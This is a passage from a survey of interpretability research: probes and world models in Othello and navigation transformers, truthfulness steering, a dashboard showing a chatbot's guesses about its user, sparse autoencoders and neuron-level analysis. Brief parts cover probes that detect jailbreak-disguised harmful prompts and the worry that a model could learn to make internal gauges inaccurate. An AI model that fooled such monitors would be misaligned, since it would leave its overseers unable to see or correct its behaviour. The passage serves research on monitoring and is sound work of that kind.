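Changing one square and getting the right moves shows that the model uses information about that square, but not that it treats the same board position as the same state whatever sequence of moves led to it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why legal moves are also poor evidence that it does. They imagined a game like Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

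They therefore tested longer continuations. Two openings that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different positions should not. The synthetic Othello-GPT did well on both tests. The championship model did badly, and when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it soon produced invalid games.

The same researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan. A linear probe on the best model, which was trained on random routes, identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But for half the locations tested, the model treated two routes to the same place differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets and flyovers. When they replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 51% of its routes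 stayed valid.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small sample of move lists with these labels, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move lists that led to the same board. Out of a perfect 1, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. The trained models tended to give similar labels to different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the models often got squares wrong but predicted a board with exactly the right legal moves. The models seem to recover only as much of the board as they need to predict the next move, which may not be enough for another task.

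Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree with Vafa and his co-authors about the taxi model. In the version trained on random routes, they found directions in the activations for nearly every intersection, along with information about the streets connecting them. When they shifted the represented position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn went to the destination in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could check. They also found a separate "compass" for the direction of the goal. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

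On this account, the model's map is accurate, and errors occur when the model misrepresents its position on it. The directions for 4,516 intersections overlap heavily, so when the position signal is weak, the direction for the wrong intersection can become active. This happens most when a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the test of equivalent continuations, and a probe found the correct shared intersection for every pair.

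This is good evidence against the claim that the model had no proper map. It is weaker evidence that the model is reliable, because an accurate map is of little use if the model still gives wrong directions. The detailed analysis also covers only the random-route model, which was the most coherent of the three on the earlier tests. Both sides found that these networks group together states with the same legal moves, so part of the dispute is about how much a network must represent before it counts as having a world model.

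In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) at Harvard looked for the rules of Othello in a model's activations, rather than the state of the board. Their probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activation changes from one move to the next, and compares these changes before and after a suspect move. Its AUROC was about 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. They did not test whether pushing an activation towards "illegal" makes the model break a rule, so it is unknown whether the model uses this information.

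### Pushing a model towards true answers

Language models sometimes give false answers even when their activations distinguish true from false. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to exploit this in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, they trained a linear probe on each attention head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. Overall, probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

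The method then shifts the output of the most informative heads while the model writes each token:

new head output = old head output + α · s · θ

Here θ is the "truthful" direction for that head, s is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength of the intervention. The researchers chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. They tried both the probe's weights and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers as θ. They scored answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing to answer. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without any intervention, 31.2% with a random direction and 34.8% with the probe's weights. The difference of averages gave the highest score, 42.3%, even though the probe's weights were better at separating true answers from false ones.

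The gains were larger on models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. The method also slightly improved results on three other sets of questions without adjustment. But stronger interventions made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. Vicuna also got worse at predicting ordinary web text, and its average error (cross-entropy) rose from 2.63 to 3.36. On LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 51.4% for both together.

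These results show that the chosen directions can affect whether an answer is true. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses those directions when it answers. A push of 15 standard deviations takes a head's activations far outside their usual range and may have effects that never occur in ordinary use. TruthfulQA also mostly tests whether a model avoids popular myths, so the directions may represent something narrower than truth. The researchers did not claim to understand what the push did inside the model.

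### Showing users how a chatbot represents them

The Harvard lab has also shown probe readings to ordinary users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that displays estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, based on the model's activations. The model was LLaMa2Chat-13B, another open model from Meta.

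To train the probes on users with known attributes, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations, playing users of each type. After the last user message, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation at its final token. They trained a second set, the control probes, on the activation at the end of the user's message, and used the weights of these probes to change how the model represented the user. To test the effect, they asked the model 30 questions per attribute while steering it in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which type of user.

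| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy of reading probes | Success of edits with control probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

Edits with the reading probes succeeded less often, between 80% and 93% of the time, although those probes were slightly more accurate at reading. The most accurate detector of truthfulness was also not the most effective way to control it.

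The edits exposed behaviour that a user would struggle to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the accuracy on artificial conversations. Across all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A wrong reading could still be informative about the chatbot. One man saw that the panel listed him as female, which matched the dresses the chatbot kept recommending to him.

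Participants could also change the settings and ask for a new answer. When one moved socioeconomic status towards low, the model shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three said they got more detailed answers after setting gender to male. Participants generally wanted to see the panel, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average. But five found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, so the study is weak evidence of how the wider public would react.

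Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the general case for such displays in *Dashboards for AI*. Cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, they note, but a chatbot offers users only conversation, and it may be unable or unwilling to describe parts of its internal state. They especially want displays of how the model represents the user and how it represents itself, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. A few reliable readings could help even if the rest of the network is not understood. They also hope regulators could use common gauges to set limits, just as speed limits rely on speedometers.

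Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that an attacker could watch the gauges to find prompts that push a chatbot into a harmful state, though they think the benefits outweigh this risk. They also acknowledge that a model might learn to make the gauges inaccurate, and that some accurate readings may hurt a user's feelings, such as a coding assistant's estimate of the user's skill. Their argument depends on the gauges reflecting what drives the chatbot's behaviour, which accuracy on labelled conversations cannot establish.

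A probe that beats a suitable control shows that information is present in an activation. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and get the specific change in output they predicted. The Othello edits meet this standard better than the truthfulness experiment does, because the rules determine exactly which moves the model should predict after each edit.

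## Can a language model's activations be split into readable features?

Researchers can use a probe to find only the properties they have thought to look for. To read a user's age from a chatbot's activations, the Harvard researchers first had to choose age and collect labelled conversations. A model that can discuss almost anything presumably represents many properties that nobody has listed, including some that a safety team would want to know about. Since 2023, much of the field has tried to find all the properties at once by splitting activations into features without using labels.

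### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

Neurons were the obvious candidates for features. A researcher can collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. This worked for some neurons in vision networks, but one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

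Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) recalls that Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023 on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

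The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the features as directions that are not at right angles to one another, which lets more of them fit into the same space. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

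d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Taking its dot product with each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the same procedure gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but halves their strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

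The first neuron's value in this example is f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the strengths of the three features. Because the value depends on all three, the neuron is hard to interpret even though each feature has its own direction. If real networks work this way, researchers should look for these directions instead of trying to interpret individual neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

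A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for a large set of directions from which it can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x, a vector of n numbers, into a much longer vector f(x) in which most entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the entries of f(x) "latents", because nobody knows in advance whether they match the features that the language model uses.

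Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of nonzero latents times a constant λ. With only the first term, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every activation, and with only the second it would use none. With both, activating one more latent lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ.

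The function σ decides which latents are active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain the problem with this in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Suppose the encoder computes (0.3, 1.2, −0.4) for three latents, but only the second feature is present. ReLU gives (0.3, 1.2, 0), so the first latent is active by mistake. Subtracting 0.5 from every value before applying ReLU fixes this but gives (0, 0.7, 0), which understates the second feature.

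Their solution, JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold θ, setting values below it to zero and leaving higher ones unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 for all three latents, (0.3, 1.2, −0.4) becomes (0, 1.2, 0). If the second latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and b_dec is zero, the decoder outputs 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96). For an original activation of (0.7, 1.0), the squared error is 0.02² + 0.04² = 0.002. The one active latent adds a penalty of λ = 0.01, so the total loss is 0.012.

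JumpReLU is harder to train than ReLU. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on which latents are active for a given input, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust the threshold. But over many inputs, a few values lie close enough to the threshold for the change to matter. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the values in a narrow window around each threshold to estimate how the average loss would change. This also let them penalise the number of active latents directly. Earlier SAE training penalised the sum of the latents' values, which is easier but makes the values too small.

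JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, rebuilt its activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same average number of active latents. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents. The two kinds had about equally interpretable latents in human ratings and automated tests. Both had some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and were often hard to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% in a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 latents.

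### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Training SAEs for every part of a model takes far more computing power than training a few probes, and more than most academic groups had. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs. They have over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. The collection covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion one. In each layer of the two smaller models, Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream. The work took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

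To check a sparse autoencoder (SAE), Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Replacing the residual stream did more damage than replacing the output of one attention or MLP layer. They suggest this is because every later layer depends on the stream, whereas a single layer adds only a small part of it.

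Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data, and its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total. Every layer has SAEs, which rebuild a single activation, and transcoders, which imitate an MLP's calculation. Two variants, skip-transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, are for following calculations that take several steps or extend across layers. Some of the tools are for the chat versions of Gemma 3.

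The SAEs come in several sizes and levels of sparsity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested the ones with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. It lists three target ranges for the average number of active latents: 10 to 20, 30 to 60, and 60 to 150. A researcher can therefore choose between fewer active latents and a more accurate reconstruction.

Gemma Scope 2 also adopted Matryoshka training to address two known flaws. In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides one general concept among many narrow latents. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a narrower latent activates instead. For instance, a latent for words that begin with S might be inactive on "short" because another latent responds to that word. Matryoshka training requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes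 the first, and so on. Because the first group is small, its latents have to stay general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and found much less splitting and absorption than in other designs, but slightly worse reconstruction.

Google DeepMind intends the collection for studying jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), refusals, hallucinations and flattery of users. It also suggests using the collection to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal state and to audit AI agents. In its demonstration, a latent that seems to represent online scams is active when the model reads a fraudulent email. The release describes how researchers might use such latents but does not compare them with simpler tools on any of these problems.

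### Testing the latents on real tasks

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how easy their latents were to describe. A common automated method has a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then tests how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new texts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, point out that the average score can be misleading. An SAE could have thousands of latents that each detect one two-word phrase, plus a few unreadable ones that account for most of the reconstruction, and still score very well. They recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

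The researchers also wanted a test that did not depend on interpretability, so they used SAEs to detect harmful intent. The classifier had to flag prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Some of the harmful prompts were disguised with jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions. Some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that were absent from the training data.

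On this second, out-of-distribution set, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999. Probes with about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new set, and the best single latent could not even fit the training set. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on the new data. An ordinary probe uses every entry of an activation, so it might pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

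The SAEs had lost information, which was part of the problem. An ordinary linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on the new set, than one trained on the original activations. This doesn't explain the whole result, and it may also be that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that the SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

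Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a similar objection in the comments. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that this could be false even if an SAE split activations perfectly. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection limits what the experiment can show about how well SAEs describe a model, but it doesn't make SAEs more useful for detecting harmful prompts.

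The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. While looking for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers found one for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by using punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

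Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. For each task, the team used validation data to choose the best of five kinds of ordinary probe, then scored it on separate test data. They repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs added something useful, the test score should have risen.

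With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tested conditions where they expected readable latents to help more. With few training examples or very uneven classes, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement. SAE probes also did no better than a standard linear probe when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. The SAEs again helped find mislabelled examples and accidental patterns, but the researchers got similar results by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores.

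In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called SAEs "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses about what a model is doing. He said they work less well than linear probes and steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change behaviour, for detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind. The two studies strongly support his claim about known concepts. There is less support for his claim about hypotheses, since Kantamneni and colleagues could make the same discoveries with simpler tools, and one of the DeepMind researchers wrote in the comments that it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than less resource-intensive methods.

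### The shape of a concept

At Harvard, Hindupur, Lubana, Fel and Ba offered one explanation for such failures in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025). They argue that every SAE design assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts, and misses concepts arranged differently.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when w · x + b exceeds some value, where w holds the latent's encoder weights and b is a constant. The activations x that meet this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents small, medium and large objects by the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, a latent can isolate "large" by being active above 2.5, or "small" by being active below 1.5, but no single boundary isolates "medium". A TopK latent can have a more flexible region because its activity also depends on the other latents. But a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input,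 although some concepts need more dimensions than others. For example, earlier research found that truth corresponds roughly to one direction in some models, whereas the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions.

The researchers tested both problems on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They scored latents by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's examples that activate it. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster of points that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that it could not. In the other test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

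They then built an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent has a reference point and responds to activations near it. A function called sparsemax converts the squared distances into weights that add up to 1, and gives distant points a weight of zero. With squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 and a scaling factor of 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the squared distances are 0.1, 2 and 3, only the first latent is active. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and a latent can respond to a region with a boundary on every side.

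SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They also matched the parts of speech perfectly in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and SpaDE did better than the other designs on a vision model's activations. But the experiments used concepts that exclude one another, as noun and verb do in that grammar, whereas a real sentence can be sarcastic, in Portuguese and about tax at the same time. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of designing an SAE around known structure and do not claim it is the best choice in general.

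*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture a curved concept such as the days of the week. An SAE that treats concepts as directions can find a group of latents that together span the space containing the curve, while one that treats them as points can place landmarks along the curve. Either way, the concept corresponds to several latents, so a researcher who reads them one by one may miss it. Looking at groups may also give more consistent results. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual features can change between independently trained SAEs, while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

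### Language over time

Another explanation concerns the order of words. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, whose co-authors include Ba, Fel, Viégas and Wattenberg, point out that the usual SAE loss treats every token separately. For a text of T tokens, the sparsity penalty is λR(z₁) + … + λR(z_T), where z_t holds the latents at token t. In Bayesian terms, a penalty corresponds to a prior belief about which values are likely, and adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

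P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A product of this form means that the latents at one token are independent of those at any other, and that the number of latents follows the same distribution throughout the text. Neither assumption fits language, because a story about Harry Potter is still about him fifty words later, and a reader has more to keep track of on page ten than in the first sentence.

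In two language models, the researchers found that activations at up to 500 earlier tokens accounted for as much as 80% of the variation in the current token's activation, and that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily through a text. They also proved that when an SAE has too few active latents for the local structure, it must use different sets of latents for some activations that are very close together. This breaks a smooth shape into pieces, which may be one cause of feature splitting.

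Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism predicts as much of the activation as possible from earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encodes the rest. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, and it reconstructed them about as well as standard SAEs did.

They tested it on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "old" is a noun and "man" a verb. The predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard SAE latents grouped them according to the misleading one. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and different across events. In chat conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's, although the researchers had trained it only on the base model. The remaining part still gave familiar kinds of latents,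 such as one for optimism.

Most of these results are only correlations. In the one intervention, the model read a long random walk through a small network of words. When the researchers replaced the predictable part with that of another word in the network, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of nine words. None of the SAE codes allowed this kind of edit. The predictable part is also dense (many of its entries can be active at once), so it does not provide the short list of readable features that made SAEs attractive. The method worked best in the middle layers, and the researchers thought standard SAEs might suit later ones.

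### The case for reading neurons directly

All of these methods assume that neurons are the wrong units to study, an assumption that several papers questioned in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE latents do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

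Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, went further in his October 2026 essay, arguing that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. He and Chris Olah had found the best-known example in 2019 in a vision network called InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

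He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural components but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the small ones should have mixed unrelated concepts in one neuron. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is good evidence about one family of vision networks, but it may not apply to language models, which have far more concepts to represent.

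For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's role gradually expands to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

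His Goodfire colleagues published more detailed measurements on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than their others.

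They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The second test is more demanding, because the random text in the first is usually easy to rule out. Both results are clearest for strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

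Even if MLP neurons can be read without SAEs, superposition may exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, because compression is much more necessary there and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, SAEs could still be useful for reading the stream.

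A larger difficulty is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An accurate label for each of those 286,000 neurons would not explain how they combined to produce one word. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out a group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

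The group also found that some of the apparent clarity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router sent them similar tokens. When the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of neurons depends less on the token.

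Shone and Dunlap (2026) are more optimistic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce "John" in response to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts about 1% of the time or less. Even for simple facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. A researcher could therefore interpret the neurons involved in recalling a fact and still have to work out how they interact.

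## What concepts do vision models form, and can people recognise them?

To find out which property of a highlighted region a vision classifier responds to, researchers have to split its activations into parts and work out what each part represents. Groups at Brown and Harvard have done this with several methods, most of them closely related to the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used on language models.

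### Factoring activations into concepts

In *CRAFT* (2022), Fel, Picard and colleagues at Brown examined a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier had labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which regions of the image mattered but not why. Their method, also called CRAFT, traced the error to two concepts, one that looked like dirt and one that looked like the ski trousers people wear to clear snow from a drive.

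To explain a label, the software collects the images that the classifier gives that label, including the ones it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. It runs every crop through most of the network and saves the activations, which form a matrix A with one row per crop and one column per neuron. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

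Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For the label "chain saw", suppose the direction for the blade is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for the engine is (0, 1, 1). A crop with the activation (4, 1, 3) then contains two units of blade and one of engine. Because no amount can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The researchers name a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

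A concept that makes sense to people may have no effect on the label, so CRAFT scores each concept's effect using Sobol indices. The same group had earlier applied these indices to regions of an image by dimming parts of the picture, whereas CRAFT randomly shrinks the amounts in U. To show where a concept appears in a new image, CRAFT draws an attribution map for the amount of that concept instead of for the label.

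Some concepts look like a mix of unrelated things because late layers merge everything that indicates the same label. CRAFT takes the 10% of image crops where such a concept is strongest and repeats the factoring at an earlier layer to split it into sub-concepts. In a test with 73 volunteers, people matched a crop to its sub-concept rather than to the parent concept about 75% of the time.

Fel and colleagues also tested CRAFT on the three prediction tasks from the 2021 Brown experiment on heatmaps. On huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 95.5% of the classifier's answers by the third round, compared with 84.1% for the best heatmaps. On leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the best heatmaps. On foxes it did not help, and people scored 49.4% in the third round, compared with 58.8% without explanations. Heatmaps had also failed on foxes, but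 the lack of information about what the evidence is, rather than just where it is, cannot fully explain that failure, because CRAFT shows both.

A year later, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that CRAFT and its rivals were all forms of dictionary learning. Each method looks for a dictionary W and amounts U that rebuild A as accurately as possible, and they differ only in the constraint they add:

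- K-means clustering assigns each crop to exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the concept directions at right angles.
- CRAFT's factoring forbids negative numbers.
- An SAE computes U with a small neural network and limits how many entries are active.

The constraint affects which concepts a method can find. Clustering cannot describe a crop that shows both a hand and a blade. PCA looks for the directions along which images differ most, so it may miss the dog's head if every picture of a dog includes one. On the classifier ResNet50, PCA rebuilt the activations most accurately, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for CRAFT's factoring and 0.66 for clustering. But PCA's concepts changed the most when the researchers used different subsets of the images. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this account to concept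 bottleneck models, which engineers train to predict a list of human-chosen concepts before giving an answer.

### Concepts that change from run to run

SAEs rebuild activations better than the older methods and can handle far more data, but they are seriously unstable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues at Harvard (2025) trained the same SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and got very different dictionaries. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another.

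This can happen because many dictionaries rebuild the same data equally well. Suppose all activations lie on the line between (2, 1) and (1, 2), and an SAE has two latents that can both be active at once. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuild every activation perfectly, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) do too, as does any other pair with all the data between them. The random starting weights may determine which pair the SAE learns.

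An archetypal SAE requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to one. In the example, both entries would have to lie on the line itself, and only its two ends could rebuild everything. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the researchers first reduced them to 32,000 cluster centres. Using C for the matrix of centres, the dictionary is

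D = WC + Λ

Each row of W holds the weights for one entry. Λ is a small correction that lets entries move outside the range of the centres, because the centres miss the most extreme activations.

To measure stability, the researchers matched up the entries of two dictionaries as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0. They reported these results for DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images:

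| Method | Stability | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Convex matrix factoring | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Archetypal SAE (with Λ) | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as roughly half the concepts reappearing in a second run. But the score is an average, so it would be the same if every concept had shifted partway. The archetypal SAE is still clearly more stable, and it loses almost no accuracy. Some of its stability may come from where training starts, since each entry in the published pseudocode begins at one of the cluster centres instead of in a random direction.

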